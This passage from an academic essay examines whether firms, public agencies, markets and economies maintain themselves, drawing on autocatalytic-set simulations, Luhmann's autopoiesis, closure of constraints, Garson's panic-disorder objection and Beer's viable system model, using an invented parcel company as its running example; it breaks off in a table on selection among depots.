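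Every new good comes with a process that makes it, and each good has the same small chance p of enabling any given process. A run of the model ends once there are at least 1,000 goods. Hordijk and Kauffman did 1,000 runs for each of 16 values of p. They almost never found an autocatalytic set when p was below 0.003, and almost always found one when it was above 0.006. At 0.0044, where each good enables between five and six processes on average, about half the runs produced one.

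In about 330 of the roughly 500 successful runs at that value, the set covered all or nearly all of the economy. In a single run with a higher p, a set appeared at step 190 with 337 of the economy's 405 processes, and six steps later it covered nearly all of them. Hordijk and Kauffman then deleted the processes of this final set one at a time. Most deletions had little effect, but a few reduced the set to almost nothing.

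Hordijk and Kauffman conclude that these results "strongly support" the claim that the economy is an autocatalytic set, which seems too strong. Their model assigns the enabling conditions at random and uses no data from any real economy. It also lets a process run with just one enabling condition, while a delivery in the parcel company needs four together. The simulations support only the claim that an economy will probably contain such a set if its goods are useful enough in making other goods. Electricity and computers help to make many things, but nobody has shown this for goods in general.

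The most telling result for firms is that the size of a self-sustaining set can depend heavily on what one counts as supplied. When Hordijk and Kauffman let the ten starting goods act as enabling conditions, some of the smallest sets consisted of a single process, which turned one supplied good into a new good with the help of another. A separate run, in which the starting goods could not act as enabling conditions, produced a set of 1,101 processes, and the smallest self-sustaining sets they sampled inside it had between about 360 and 470. The parcel company needs only eight processes because its list of supplies already includes courts, vehicles and people who can read.

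### Firms as collections of skills

Hordijk and Kauffman's simulated economies contain goods and processes but no firms. Padgett, McMahan and Zhong (2009) included firms in *Economic Production as Chemistry II*, but only as containers for skills. They extended the model from *Economic production as chemistry* by Padgett, Lee and Collier (2003), and wrote the new version as a chapter for *The Emergence of Organizations and Markets*, which John Padgett edited with Walter Powell. According to Dilaver Kalkan's review, the book combines research on the biochemical origins of life with social network analysis.

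A skill in this model is a rule for turning one product into another. The simulation scatters 200 skills at random over 100 firms on a grid, and each firm can trade with its eight neighbours. At every step, the simulation picks a skill at random and draws a product from a common stock. If the skill fits the product, the firm with that skill transforms the product and passes the result to a random neighbour. If the neighbour can transform it further, the simulation copies one of the two skills to represent learning by doing, then deletes a random skill from any firm to represent forgetting. A firm that loses all its skills shuts down permanently.

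Groups of neighbouring firms in the model often survive by trading with one another, although nobody plans anything. A group lasts only if it contains at least one chain of skills that loops back to its start, for example by turning product 1 into 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1. These loops typically run through several firms, and a firm may depend on a loop that it cannot complete alone.

Dividing skills among separate firms on the grid allowed some loops of five or more skills to survive. When Padgett and colleagues instead let any skill pass products to any other, simple loops of up to four skills always survived, but longer ones never did, because some skill in the loop eventually died out.

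It also mattered which firm learned from a trade. When a trade added a copy of the sender's skill, busy skills tended to crowd out the neighbours they depended on, whereas copying the receiver's skill led busy skills to strengthen their neighbours. In a version with every possible skill and plentiful supplies, loops of three or more different skills survived in about 80% of runs when receivers learned, compared with 10–20% when senders did. The surviving groups averaged about eight firms when receivers learned.

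Padgett and colleagues add that putting all the skills into one firm would end the trade that renews them. But this follows from their rule that skills grow only when a product passes between firms. The parcel company trains its own drivers, so we can't use the model to judge whether one firm could maintain all its skills alone. The model does show how a group of firms can maintain skills that no member could maintain separately, without any of them intending to.

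### A tax office

A tax office has many of the same constraints as the parcel company, including trained staff, a payroll, a building, and procedures for checking returns. It also has legal powers to demand information, which the legislature grants and the courts enforce. The main difference is that the tax it collects typically goes to the treasury, and the office's own income is a budget voted by the legislature.

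If the boundary is around the tax office, its budget belongs on the list of supplies. Training, payroll and record-keeping would then continue without tax collection, because the budget would still pay for them. In principle, the office could maintain itself forever without collecting any tax. The parcel company, however, could not stop delivering, because every other part of it depends, directly or indirectly, on the income from deliveries.

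In practice, the legislature would notice the missing money. The office's work is linked to its upkeep through the treasury and the legislature, so the link appears only if the boundary is drawn around the state. Within that boundary, taxes fund the treasury, which funds the office, which collects the taxes. Removing tax collection would then also remove the office, at least once the state could no longer borrow. It would also remove the courts and the state register, which were on the parcel company's list of supplies.

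A tax office also learns about its surroundings differently from a market. McQuade (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and the anticipatory firm*, points out that in a bureaucracy, whether a government department or a large company, what a junior employee notices has to pass up through a chain of managers, and may be late or garbled by the time it reaches the person who can act on it. A private firm can at least check itself against its profits, though McQuade calls them a lagging indicator, while a tax office has no profits to check.

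### A market

The market for parcel delivery in the company's region has no payroll, staff or head office, but it does have constraints, including the going rate for a parcel. The rate shapes each negotiation between a shop and a carrier, and a single deal hardly changes it. Carriers and shops maintain the rate by trading, since a carrier that asks for much more tends to lose business. People outside the market provide most of its other constraints, such as contract law, money and roads.

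McQuade (2019), in *Organization, Anticipation, and Closure in Markets and Science*, describes markets in general as a loop of three processes:

- Exchange turns goods and people's preferences into a structure of prices.
- Entrepreneurship turns prices into plans.
- Production turns plans, resources and existing goods into new goods.

McQuade calls such a system anticipatory. He takes the term from Robert Rosen, who used it for systems that contain a model of their surroundings and act on its predictions. In a market, prices serve as the model. If fuel becomes scarce, its price rises, and a carrier that doesn't know why may still plan to buy electric vans.

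All three of McQuade's processes survive the algorithm if there is a starting stock of goods and the supplies include property and contract. Without property and contract, the algorithm removes exchange first, then entrepreneurship for lack of prices, and finally production for lack of plans. McQuade acknowledges this dependence, saying that the loop needs no outside process "apart from the maintenance of some fundamental constraints", but he leaves open how anyone maintains them. He also denies that a market is closed in the way an organism is, because people pursuing their own ends drive the processes, and the market does not produce those people.

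McQuade's account of firms has a similar loop. Staff share what they learn about customers and suppliers, which builds a common understanding of the firm and its surroundings. Some staff use that understanding to propose new services, managers choose among the proposals, and the firm carries out the ones they choose. Staff then learn from how customers react. McQuade thinks that in a small firm under one dominant person, most of this happens in that person's head, which may well be true of the parcel company.

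This loop explains how a firm adapts, but it explains much less about how the firm stays in existence. McQuade sets aside accounting, building maintenance and the training of staff for current operations, which make up much of what the tables above describe. A full account of a firm would need both his loop and the tables.

### Where to draw the boundary

Whether an institution sustains itself therefore depends a good deal on where one draws its boundary. All eight of the parcel company's supplies come from outside the company, but most of them come from inside the national economy, if that includes public bodies. Refineries make the fuel, shops provide the parcels and orders, and taxes, including the company's own, pay for the courts. The economy as a whole needs only sunlight, land, minerals and imports from outside. A firm is much less closed than the economy it belongs to, and a country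 that imports a lot is less closed than the world economy.

The dependence is also one-sided, because the parcel company needs courts that could easily do without it. If it closed, its customers would move to a rival. Hordijk and Kauffman's deletions suggest that removing a single process from a large economy might usually have as little effect. Montévil and Mossio's count of dependences levels off at an organism's edge, but for the parcel company it would probably keep rising beyond the depot to include the garage, the bank and the drivers' homes.

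If mutual upkeep is what gives a system a purpose of its own, the economy is a stronger candidate than the parcel company. How strong also depends on whether people count as part of it. One could treat their working hours as a supply that the economy uses but does not make, like sunlight. Or one could include households, where wages buy the food and care that produce next week's workers and, eventually, the next generation of them. The economy is then more nearly closed, and people are among the parts it maintains. McQuade's description of the market is closer to the first view. People's preferences enter his loop from outside, and he calls consumption a side effect from the system's point of view, though one with indirect effects that the market needs in order to function.

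## The dispute over whether social systems maintain themselves

Theorists who think that institutions maintain themselves have to decide whether people are parts of an institution or something it draws on from outside. They disagree about this, and critics can object to either answer.

### Decisions that lead to decisions

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann developed a theory in the 1980s in which a social system consists only of communications, and the people who communicate belong to its environment. In this theory, an organisation is a social system whose communications are mainly decisions.

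The sociologist Grothe-Hammer explains that in Luhmann's theory a decision is fragile, because announcing it reveals that there were other options, and somebody can always ask why those were rejected. Organisations cope with this by making further decisions. If the owner of the parcel company decides to open a second depot, the dispatcher has to decide which vans to move there, and the sales manager has to decide whether to look for customers nearby. If the rent goes up, the owner must decide whether to keep the depot. In *Organisaatio Luhmannin autopoieettisen systeemiteorian mukaan tulkittuna*, a Finnish article on the theory, Hyyryläinen describes decisions as events that link to past and future decisions.

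Luhmann took the word "autopoiesis" from Maturana and Varela but widened its meaning. Berrisford, in *Luhmann’s Autopoietic Social System*, quotes David Seidl's remark that Luhmann tried to abstract from the biological concept rather than apply it directly. In the abstract version, a system is autopoietic if its elements produce all its elements. Molecules do this in a cell, and decisions are supposed to do it in an organisation.

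The idea is attractive because clubs and businesses seem to keep their identity even when their structure changes completely and all their components are replaced, as Mingers notes in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*. The lamp company that now makes sensors is an example. It is hard to say what has lasted since 1920 if the company consists of its people, but if it consists of decisions, there is an unbroken chain of them.

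Maturana, Varela and their colleague Ricardo Uribe published a test for autopoiesis in 1974, which theorists call the six-point key. In simplified form, it consists of these questions:

1. Does the system have identifiable boundaries?
2. Does it have components?
3. Do the properties of the components determine how they interact and change?
4. Do the components at the boundary form it through their relations with one another?
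5. Do the system's components produce those boundary components, using earlier components or material from outside?
6. Do they produce the other components too, apart from any permanent ones that production needs?

A system is autopoietic if the answer to every question in the key is yes. Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, applied the key to firms and concluded that they can qualify as autopoietic, but only as systems in a "communicative space". The components of such a system are what Radosavljevic calls the employees' firm-specific communicative sub-domains, not the employees themselves. A parcel company driver's sub-domain would presumably include what she says to the dispatcher about her route but not what she says to her children.

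Radosavljevic adds that a firm's self-production is tied to the physical self-production of its employees, so the firm passes the test only with the help of bodies that also pass it. *Social Autopoiesis?* (2014) treats the same six rules as a strict test and warns that finding a boundary and some independent behaviour is not enough. An investigator also has to observe how the components produce one another, where they are, and when they interact. An investigator can do this for the molecules in a membrane, but it's much less clear what would count as the location of a conversation about routes.

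### Hegel's state and Haff's technosphere

In *Social Organisms. Hegel's Organizational View of Social Functions*, James (2019) argues that Hegel held an early version of the organisational account and applied it to the state. The parts of Hegel's state are its powers, not its citizens. The legislature weighs possible aims, the crown chooses one, and the executive applies it to particular cases. Together they form and carry out what Hegel calls the will of the state.

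On James's reading, Hegel thought that each power of the state channels and helps to maintain the activity of the others. A modern parliament, for example, approves the money that pays the civil service, and officials organise the elections that fill the parliament's seats. Hegel rejected the idea of checks and balances, in which each power exists independently and holds the others back. He thought this could produce an equilibrium but not "a living unity". Using a definition of function from Mossio and colleagues, James concludes that each power has a function because it contributes something distinct to a state that in turn maintains that power.

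For Hegel, a constitution in this sense is a process rather than a document. No assembly can simply manufacture one, because the process of governing continually produces it, and the written rules are part of what that process works on. Hegel also accepted that some actual states lack this structure, so James reads his theory as an idealised model. James says it is "an open, empirical question" whether real social systems have this structure.

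The geologist Peter Haff draws the boundary much wider, around the worldwide technological system, including the people and institutions in it. He calls this system the technosphere and argues that it has purposes of its own. The wider boundary avoids one difficulty with firms, since it includes van makers, courts and drivers' households. But his claim is hard to test, because there is only one technosphere and nobody can remove its courts to see what else would fail. Even if its parts maintain one another, it would not follow that anything steers the whole towards survival.

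### Producing and prompting

Varela thought his concept of autopoiesis did not apply to social systems, because he understood it to involve physical production and a boundary in space. A cell's chemistry makes the membrane that encloses it, but a firm does not produce its drivers or a physical boundary around them. He preferred the broader term "autonomous" for social systems. Maturana also resisted calling them autopoietic, though less firmly, and described societies as a medium in which people carry on their own autopoiesis.

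Luhmann avoided this problem by treating decisions as the components of a firm, since a firm makes its decisions but not its drivers. Mingers believes that there are still major problems in calling social systems autopoietic, and one of them concerns the word "produce". An enzyme with the right molecules around it acts without anyone having to decide anything. When an owner's decision to open a depot prompts the dispatcher to decide about vans, the dispatcher still has to make the second decision, and she may never make it if she is ill or thinks the idea is stupid.

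A defender of Luhmann could point out that an enzyme also needs raw material and energy, and that people's time and attention are perhaps the raw material of decisions. This argument is more convincing if decisions are described as constraints. The decision to open a depot channels the dispatcher's working hours into a particular further decision, and it is still in force afterwards. So earlier decisions help to determine later ones without being used up, which is roughly what Luhmann wanted. But the defender has to give up the claim that decisions produce one another entirely, because somebody has to supply the hours and the judgement.

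Leaving people out therefore makes the remaining parts depend on a very large outside supply. Putting people back in causes a different problem.

### Members with lives of their own

If institutions are like organisms, their parts are unusually independent. A driver at the parcel company can work for a rival at weekends, vote for a party that wants to tax vans, or resign, whereas a liver cell has no such options.

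A part's independence doesn't rule out closure. Mossio and Bich hold that the cells in an animal's body are themselves closed systems, so a part can maintain itself and still belong to a larger self-maintaining system. They also have no objection in principle to calling an ecosystem closed, although many of its animals could live elsewhere. A driver's freedom to leave might just mean that the firm is a looser system than an animal.

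One could also treat the job, rather than the person who does it, as the part. Hegel (as James reads him), Luhmann and Radosavljevic all do something like this. A company maintains the job of driver through its payroll, routes and training, and the job, unlike the driver, does not exist apart from the company. For Hegel this is more than a technical convenience, because he thinks of an organ as essentially subservient to the whole. It seems harmless to say that a finance ministry exists only for the sake of the state, but alarming to say it about the people who work there.

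Neither reply deals with the fact that an institution's members can decide what happens to it, whereas an animal's cells don't decide whether the animal should go on living. The owner of the parcel company can close it because she wants to retire, even if it is making money and all its parts are in good repair. So even if the company has a purpose of its own, that purpose would be one among several, and the owner's could easily override it.

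### Elster's missing mechanism

The social theorist Jon Elster raised a more general objection, about explanation. Sociologists used to explain customs by their benefits to a group. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) cites Robert Merton's example of Hopi ceremonies intended to bring rain. The ceremonies can't bring rain, so Merton looked to an unintended effect, which is to strengthen the ties within the group.

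Elster set out what such an explanation would have to show. An effect F explains a practice X in a group Z only if:

1. F is an effect of X;
2. F benefits Z;
3. the people who carry out X do not intend F;
4. the people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it;
5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Elster complained that most functional explanations assume the fifth condition. Even if the ceremonies strengthen ties and strong ties are good for the group, somebody still has to show how the stronger ties lead people to hold the ceremony again next year.

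Defenders of the organisational account can accept this demand, and some have. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, quotes the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, who says that anyone who attributes functions to social institutions is committed to some feedback mechanism other than natural selection, unless natural selection produced them. For the parcel company, the mechanism is delivery income, which pays the drivers who make the next deliveries, and anybody can check it in the company's accounts.

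The parcel company still fails Elster's third and fourth conditions, because the owner knows that deliveries pay the wages. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call these two conditions "an enormous mistake", since hardly any lasting practice has effects that nobody intends or recognises. They are probably right. But without the two conditions, a critic can say that people's intentions are enough to explain what they do. On this view, the driver comes to work because she wants the money, and the explanation doesn't need to include what keeps the company going.

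A worker's wish for money explains why she turns up, given that there is a wage, but an explanation of why there is still a wage has to include deliveries and customers. The two explanations are compatible, although the loop would stop within a day without people's intentions.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa do not think this rescues the organisational account for sociology. They call the account "a compelling theory of biological autonomy" but "not particularly relevant to sociology", because the things sociologists study are not bounded living organisms and do not cease to exist when someone tampers with their parts. They point out that both sides in politics have misused the comparison between societies and organisms. Some theorists concluded that every existing institution must be good for society, while some Marxists treated every institution as serving the survival of capitalism.

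This is a fair complaint about "society" and "capitalism", where it is often unclear what would count as ceasing to exist. It is weaker against firms, which do cease to exist. A parcel company that cannot collect payments will close fairly quickly. An organism, too, can sometimes survive losing a part. Merton himself thought researchers should investigate how tightly integrated a social system is, and James says much the same about closure. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa prefer to explain the existence of institutions through a history of selection or reinforcement, in which some practices spread or last because of their effects. Selection among organisations might be a second mechanism of the kind Elster wanted.

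Elster dismissed the comparison between societies and organisms as a source of "pseudoexplanations". James answers him differently, arguing that Hegel used the comparison to form the concept of distinct parts that depend on one another, not to infer that the state has functions. This clears Hegel of a bad argument, but people still have to look for actual cases of the concept.

### Closure outside biology

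Mossio and Bich doubt that closure occurs outside the living world, which seems to count against the parcel company having it. They argue that closure needs many different structures, each complex enough to channel a process that helps to maintain the others. Apart from theoretical models and computer simulations, they know of no clear chemical example that doesn't involve living things. They suspect that any such example would be so complex that biologists would place it at the edge of life.

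But Mossio and Bich count a system as non-biological only if no living thing is among the constraints that make it up. They allow that a large climate-regulating system might be closed if it includes organisms. An institution staffed by people is not obviously non-biological in this sense, so their doubt about non-biological systems doesn't apply to it directly. That does not make the institution closed, and they do not discuss firms or states. Their doubt would apply to an institution with no people or other living things in it.

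Even then, their reason may not apply well here. It concerns how chemical networks could become complex enough to maintain themselves without help from living things. Engineers can design machines that repair other machines, and the result could be very complex without being close to biological. Whether such machines could maintain everything they need depends on engineering and supply, and the rarity of closure in chemistry is little evidence either way.

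### Garson's panic disorder

These objections are all about whether institutions have the right kind of circular upkeep. Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that even the right kind would not be enough to give an institution's parts functions.

He begins with an old counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but nobody would say that this is its function. Mossio and colleagues can exclude the hose because they require several distinct contributions, and the leak makes only one.

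Garson's own example meets that requirement. Somebody feels light-headed in a yoga posture and takes this as a sign of a heart attack. She becomes frightened and watches for further symptoms, the fear produces more of them, and the result is a panic attack. Psychologists have found several ways in which one attack makes others more likely:

- The person becomes more alert to unusual sensations, and so notices more that she can misread.
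- She avoids the posture, and so never finds out that it is harmless.
- Each new attack reinforces both the alertness and the false belief.

Panic disorder has distinct parts that help maintain the whole, and the whole maintains the parts. The organisational account therefore implies that the alertness has the function of helping to bring on panic attacks. But psychologists almost universally describe panic disorder as involving something that has gone wrong.

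Garson considers three ways to block the example. One comes from Gerhard Schlosser, who worked out an early version of the account and required that a system be able to bring about the same state by several routes. The mimic octopus, for instance, can hide by imitating a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake. This requirement again excludes the hose, but not panic disorder, which also has more than one route to the next attack.

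Another option is to count only contributions to the survival of a whole organism. This would deal with the panic attack example, since panic attacks don't generally help people survive. Garson objects that this restriction defeats the point of the account, which was to describe self-maintaining systems in general. Some of the account's defenders apply it to ecosystems. The restriction would also exclude firms and states by definition.

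McLaughlin's solution is that a part has a function only if what it does benefits the system. Nothing is good or bad for a hose, so its leak has no function. Garson replies that this requires an account of what it is for a system to have a good of its own, and he doubts that anyone can give one without appealing to values. This is at least as hard to do for a company. Bankruptcy is bad for the owner, the staff and the bank, but it's not clear that it is also bad for the company.

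### A backlog and a parcel company

Some institutional problems sustain themselves, as panic disorder does. Suppose a town's planning office falls behind with its decisions. Applicants write to ask what is happening, and officers spend their mornings answering the letters, which delays the decisions further. Experienced officers get tired of the complaints and leave, and their replacements work more slowly. The backlog thus causes the letters, lost mornings and resignations that help maintain it.

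It would be absurd to say that the letters' function is to preserve the backlog, or that the backlog has a purpose of its own. Similarly, if Garson is right, the fact that the parcel company's parts maintain one another would not show that the dispatch procedure has a function or that the company has a purpose. Anyone who thinks the company differs from the backlog has to explain how.

One answer is that the backlog is only a cycle, like the water cycle. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, says that panic disorder is also only a cycle, because it does not maintain itself independently of the body it occurs in. Similarly, the backlog does not pay the planning officers or repair the building, whereas the parcel company pays its drivers and replaces its vans.

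This is a real difference, but the rule Rider uses to support the reply may also exclude the parcel company. The rule, from Montévil and Mossio, is that a set of mutually dependent constraints is not closed if it belongs to a larger closed system. Panic disorder is therefore not closed, because it belongs to a person. But the parcel company belongs to an economy, so if the economy is closed, the company is not. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Mossio and Bich's statement that both an animal and its cells are closed. A defender could say that belonging to a larger system reduces a part's closure without removing it, but then panic disorder might have a little closure as well.

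Rider's other answer appeals to regulation. The nervous system regulates the heart and the adrenal glands, and in panic disorder it detects danger where there is none. The attacks are a failure by the standard of what the body needs from its alarm system. The planning office also has managers who are supposed to notice when work piles up, and the backlog is a failure by that standard. This answer is right in both cases, but only once we have decided that the system whose needs set the standard is the body or the office, rather than the disorder or the backlog.

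Garson concedes that a harmful thing can still have functions, which matters for institutions. Viruses and tumours can kill the patient, yet their parts have functions. In a tumour, cancer cells vary, and those that resist the immune system or the treatment leave more descendants. Garson thinks this selection gives the parts of a tumour their functions. He says he would be inclined to change his mind about panic disorder if it turned out to vary in ways that let it resist new therapies.

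An institution might behave like a tumour in this respect. A group of loan companies might draw up new contracts whenever regulators close a loophole, with the companies whose contracts work best growing and other lenders copying them. By Garson's standard, these contract terms would have a much better claim to a function than the letters in the planning office. But the evidence for that function would be a history of variation and selection, which the organisational account was supposed to do without. Garson has therefore conceded a point about institutions without conceding anything about the theory.

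His argument is also somewhat weaker for institutions than for bodies. He says it rests on how biologists and psychologists actually use the word "function", not only on intuition. Social scientists have no comparable agreement about the word, and many avoid it altogether, as Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out. So a theory that gives surprising functions to the parts of a firm conflicts less with settled usage than one that gives a function to panic.

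### Literal closure, degrees of closure and models

Rider doesn't put much weight on these replies, because each new condition only invites new counterexamples. Rider thinks a better defence is that closure was meant as a general model, not a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions, and should be judged by whether it helps people investigate particular systems. Rider draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who held that a model can fully achieve only two of generality, realism and precision. A very general model will fit some odd cases, and Rider thinks this is no more a fault here than in other sciences.

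One of Rider's examples is research on breast tissue by Montévil, the biologist Ana Soto and their colleagues. They grew cells in a three-dimensional gel of fibres and described five layers of constraints on the cells, including nutrition and mechanical forces. The cells also alter the fibres, which then affect other cells. Researchers can change these constraints in the laboratory to find out what each contributes to the shape of the tissue, without having to settle whether panic disorder has functions.

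There are thus at least three ways to take the claim that an institution is closed, and different conclusions survive on each.

Taken literally, the claim that social systems maintain themselves is unproven for any institution and probably false for a firm, which relies on outsiders for too much of its upkeep. An economy that includes households is a better candidate, but nobody has traced its dependencies closely enough to know. None of the objections applies to the more modest literal claim that a firm contributes to its own upkeep through parts that do different jobs, because that claim doesn't mention functions or purposes.

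Closure could also be a matter of degree. According to Rider, ecologists who use the organisational account already treat it this way. Charbel El-Hani and his colleagues attribute functions to the organisms in an ecosystem even when it is not fully closed, provided that it holds together well enough. Their example is the small community of organisms living in a bromeliad, a tropical plant. On this reading, the parcel company is slightly closed and the economy more so, and an institution can become more closed as it takes over work that outsiders used to do. These comparisons are useful, but they don't answer Garson, because a higher degree of closure is evidence of a purpose only if closure gives a system a purpose.

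If closure is treated as a model, it only needs to be useful. Someone who models the parcel company as a set of parts that maintain one another can ask what would fail if the courts closed, and the answer could be right or wrong. But the model's usefulness wouldn't prove that the company really has a purpose, just as an economic model that assumes people are perfectly rational doesn't prove that they are by predicting prices well.

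## How survival comes to steer an organisation's decisions

The parcel company's deliveries bring in the income that keeps it going, but a driver ringing a doorbell is thinking about the parcel. The company can therefore maintain itself through the effects of its activity without survival steering its decisions. Survival steers them only if they respond to what would help or harm the company's chances of surviving.

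One way to test whether survival steers a company's decisions is to change what the company needs to continue and see whether its decisions change too. Suppose the town starts paying carriers a subsidy for each van they own, and it soon brings in more than deliveries do. A company that tracks its own survival would buy vans and neglect deliveries, but so would one that tracks profit. To tell them apart, suppose a developer offers the owner more for the lease and the vans than the business could earn in twenty years. An owner who wants money will sell. If the company carries on, something other than profit is keeping it in business.

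A persistence-driven end is a state that an organisation's decisions steer towards because reaching it keeps the organisation going. Having enough cash for next month's wages might be one. Such ends can come from spending limits, staff who need their jobs, support units that look after themselves, and the failure of other organisations.

### Running out of money

Every Friday, the parcel company's bookkeeper forecasts the bank balance. She warns the owner if the forecast for the end of next month is below £40,000, about a month's wages. The owner then chases unpaid bills, puts off buying a van or asks for a larger overdraft, and stops once the forecast has recovered. This is regulation, because the owner uses the forecast to adjust spending or borrowing before the company fails.

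An owner can regulate a company effectively only with enough different responses to disturbances. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) builds on a law that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any single response, a regulator with R possible responses to D possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. For example, if a parcel company faces twelve kinds of trouble and its owner has three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible, and one of them may be bankruptcy.

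Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who had worked in the steel industry, cites an order to cut all stocks or costs by 10% as an example of a response with too little variety. With such an order, the parcel company would respond in the same way to a lost customer, more expensive fuel and a flu outbreak among its drivers. If the problem is flu, cutting the money for agency drivers makes parcels late. The company then loses contracts, which lowers its forecast and leads to another round of cuts.

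A spending limit may also have nothing to do with keeping the company alive. A bank requires a minimum balance to protect its loan, and if the company breaches that limit, the bank may demand repayment and put it out of business. The owner might respond to a falling forecast by closing the company while she can still pay everybody. The limit gives the company a persistence-driven end only where people respond to the warning by trying to keep the company going.

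A public agency that runs short of money has to persuade politicians as well as cut costs. A shortage of public money may protect the agency. *Political Learning from Rare Events* models politicians who close an agency only after learning about it. If closing an agency is costly, the model predicts that politicians will be least likely to close one when the deficit is high.

### Staff who need their jobs

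People who would lose their wages, pensions or standing if an organisation closed have a reason to find it new work when its original work ends. A well-known example is an American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised money through a campaign called the March of Dimes. It had supported the development of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and in April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine worked. The foundation had a national network of volunteers but would soon have little polio left to fight. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and it later took the name March of Dimes.

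The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation during this period and published *The Volunteers* in 1957, before the foundation changed its goal. He asked local volunteers why they had joined and how they saw the organisation. Many saw it as more than a polio charity, and Sills thought it could take up a new goal. This differs from goal displacement, in which an organisation neglects its goal, because the foundation had largely achieved its goal and needed another.

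The volunteers had no wages to protect, so the wish to keep a job can explain only what the paid staff did. Volunteers stood to lose an activity they valued and each other's company, which may have been reason enough to keep the foundation going. But they may also have thought that a working fundraising network could do a lot of good against another disease. It would help to know whether they would have given their donor lists to an existing birth defects charity that could have used them better. The foundation is also only one case, and people remember it partly because it survived, while a charity that closed after beating its disease would be less famous.

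Staff care about their own jobs, which is different from caring about the organisation. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, describes two science agencies that a new Republican majority in Congress targeted in the mid-1990s. Both ceased to exist as independent agencies. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, but most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, so its scientists could keep their jobs without saving their agency. A managing director who is due a large payment if the company is sold has a reason to look for a buyer.

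Staff may also fail to act together. Suppose the parcel company would survive if all eighteen of its people took a pay cut for six months. Each would bear the full cost of her own cut but share the benefit with seventeen others, so the best drivers may leave for a rival one at a time, even if they would all have preferred to save the company.

Outsiders can have a stake in an organisation too. Lewis points out that the politicians who create an agency often keep defending it and seeking bigger budgets for it. So even if an agency's staff don't care whether it survives, it might survive because a senator regards it as her achievement.

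### Support units that look after themselves

Beer divided every organisation that can survive into five subsystems. In the parcel company, System One is the drivers and vans that do the deliveries. System Two is the dispatcher's work of keeping them out of one another's way. System Three is day-to-day management, System Four looks outward and ahead, and System Five decides what kind of business the company is. One person may do several of these jobs.

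Beer held that System One produces the whole and that the other four systems exist to serve it. He called System One's operating units the "autopoietic generators", borrowing Maturana's vocabulary. When one of the other four starts producing itself instead of serving System One, he called this "pathological autopoiesis".

Suppose the parcel company gets complaints about late parcels and hires a quality officer. She asks drivers to fill in a form for every late delivery. The drivers make mistakes, so she hires an assistant to check the forms. The assistant finds that many forms are missing, and the two of them set up training days. After two years, the unit has three people, and its annual report lists more quality problems than ever, most of them about forms. Even if everyone is honest, the unit uses its budget to find and record problems, and that record justifies the next budget.

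In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer describes something similar in whole professions. Managers find that a technique works and train people to use it. The trained people then form a profession, protect their position, stop innovating and obstruct anyone who tries something new.

Beer had seen this in Britain in the 1950s, when specialists in work study, who analysed workers' movements to raise output, were feuding with the more mathematical practitioners of operational research. He had both groups in his department at United Steel. Over dinner he asked Lillian Gilbreth, who had pioneered work study with her husband Frank, which side Frank would take if he were still alive. She said Frank would be President of the Operational Research Society.

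A self-serving unit can preserve itself while making the organisation more likely to fail. The quality office takes money and drivers' time from deliveries, which pay for everything. So this mechanism can give a unit a persistence-driven end without giving one to the company. It stops working if the unit's budget no longer depends on its own reports. If the owner judged the quality office by how many customers complained, extra forms would not help its budget.

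Beer's evidence comes mainly from his long career advising organisations, and he gives no count of how often support units go wrong in this way. He says an experienced user of his model can find about half a dozen causes for concern within a day or so. The model may be a good diagnostic tool, or its users may find problems in almost any organisation.

It is also hard to call a unit pathological without first deciding what it ought to serve. Beer accepted that the boundaries of these systems are arbitrary and that observers read purposes into them. He recalls that in Chile in 1972 he took President Salvador Allende to be the state's System Five, until Allende told him it was the people. In the parcel company, a safety office that slows deliveries may look like a parasite to the sales manager but not to the drivers. Garson's example of panic disorder raised the same difficulty about whose needs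 set the standard.

### Selection among organisations

Organisations can also end up with habits that help them survive, even though nobody adopted the habits for that reason. Suppose 50 of 100 parcel companies never borrow more than half the value of their vans, perhaps because their founders disliked banks, and the other 50 borrow more. A recession bankrupts 30 of the heavy borrowers and 5 of the cautious companies. Cautious companies now make up 45 of the remaining 65, or 69%, up from 50%, although no owner has changed her mind about debt.

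This requires three things. Organisations must have different routines (variation). A routine must last in the organisations that have it or spread to new ones (retention). Organisations with some routines must last longer than those with others (differential survival). If companies had failed at random in the recession, the proportion of cautious ones would have stayed about the same on average.

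Unlike the bookkeeper's alarm, a selected routine doesn't respond to present danger. If loans become cheap and carriers that borrow to buy electric vans undercut everybody else, the old rule of keeping debt low could start to put the companies that follow it out of business. Selection can explain why an organisation behaves in ways that used to preserve it, but the routine keeps debt low whether or not that still helps.

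Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies this kind of theory to firms in which people and AI systems both make decisions. He compares a firm's routines to genes, but notes that firms also copy one another's practices and that people deliberately design the rules under which routines operate. In his account, selection goes on at several levels at once, among firms and among the people, teams and AI systems inside them. He describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

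w̄ · Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + average of Cov(w, π) within each group

Here π is the trait, which Harré takes to be performance, and w is fitness, meaning how much a member grows or multiplies. W and Π are each group's averages of w and π, w̄ is the overall average fitness, and Δπ̄ is the change in the average trait. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term on the right measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

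Part of an organisation can grow in ways that hold back the whole. In an invented example, two parcel companies have ten depots each. Some depots lend their spare vans to depots that are busy, while others hoard them. Hoarding helps a depot grow faster than its neighbours, but lending helps the whole company grow.

| | Lending depots | Hoarding depots | Share that lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8 become 12 | 2 become 4 | 80% falls to 75% |
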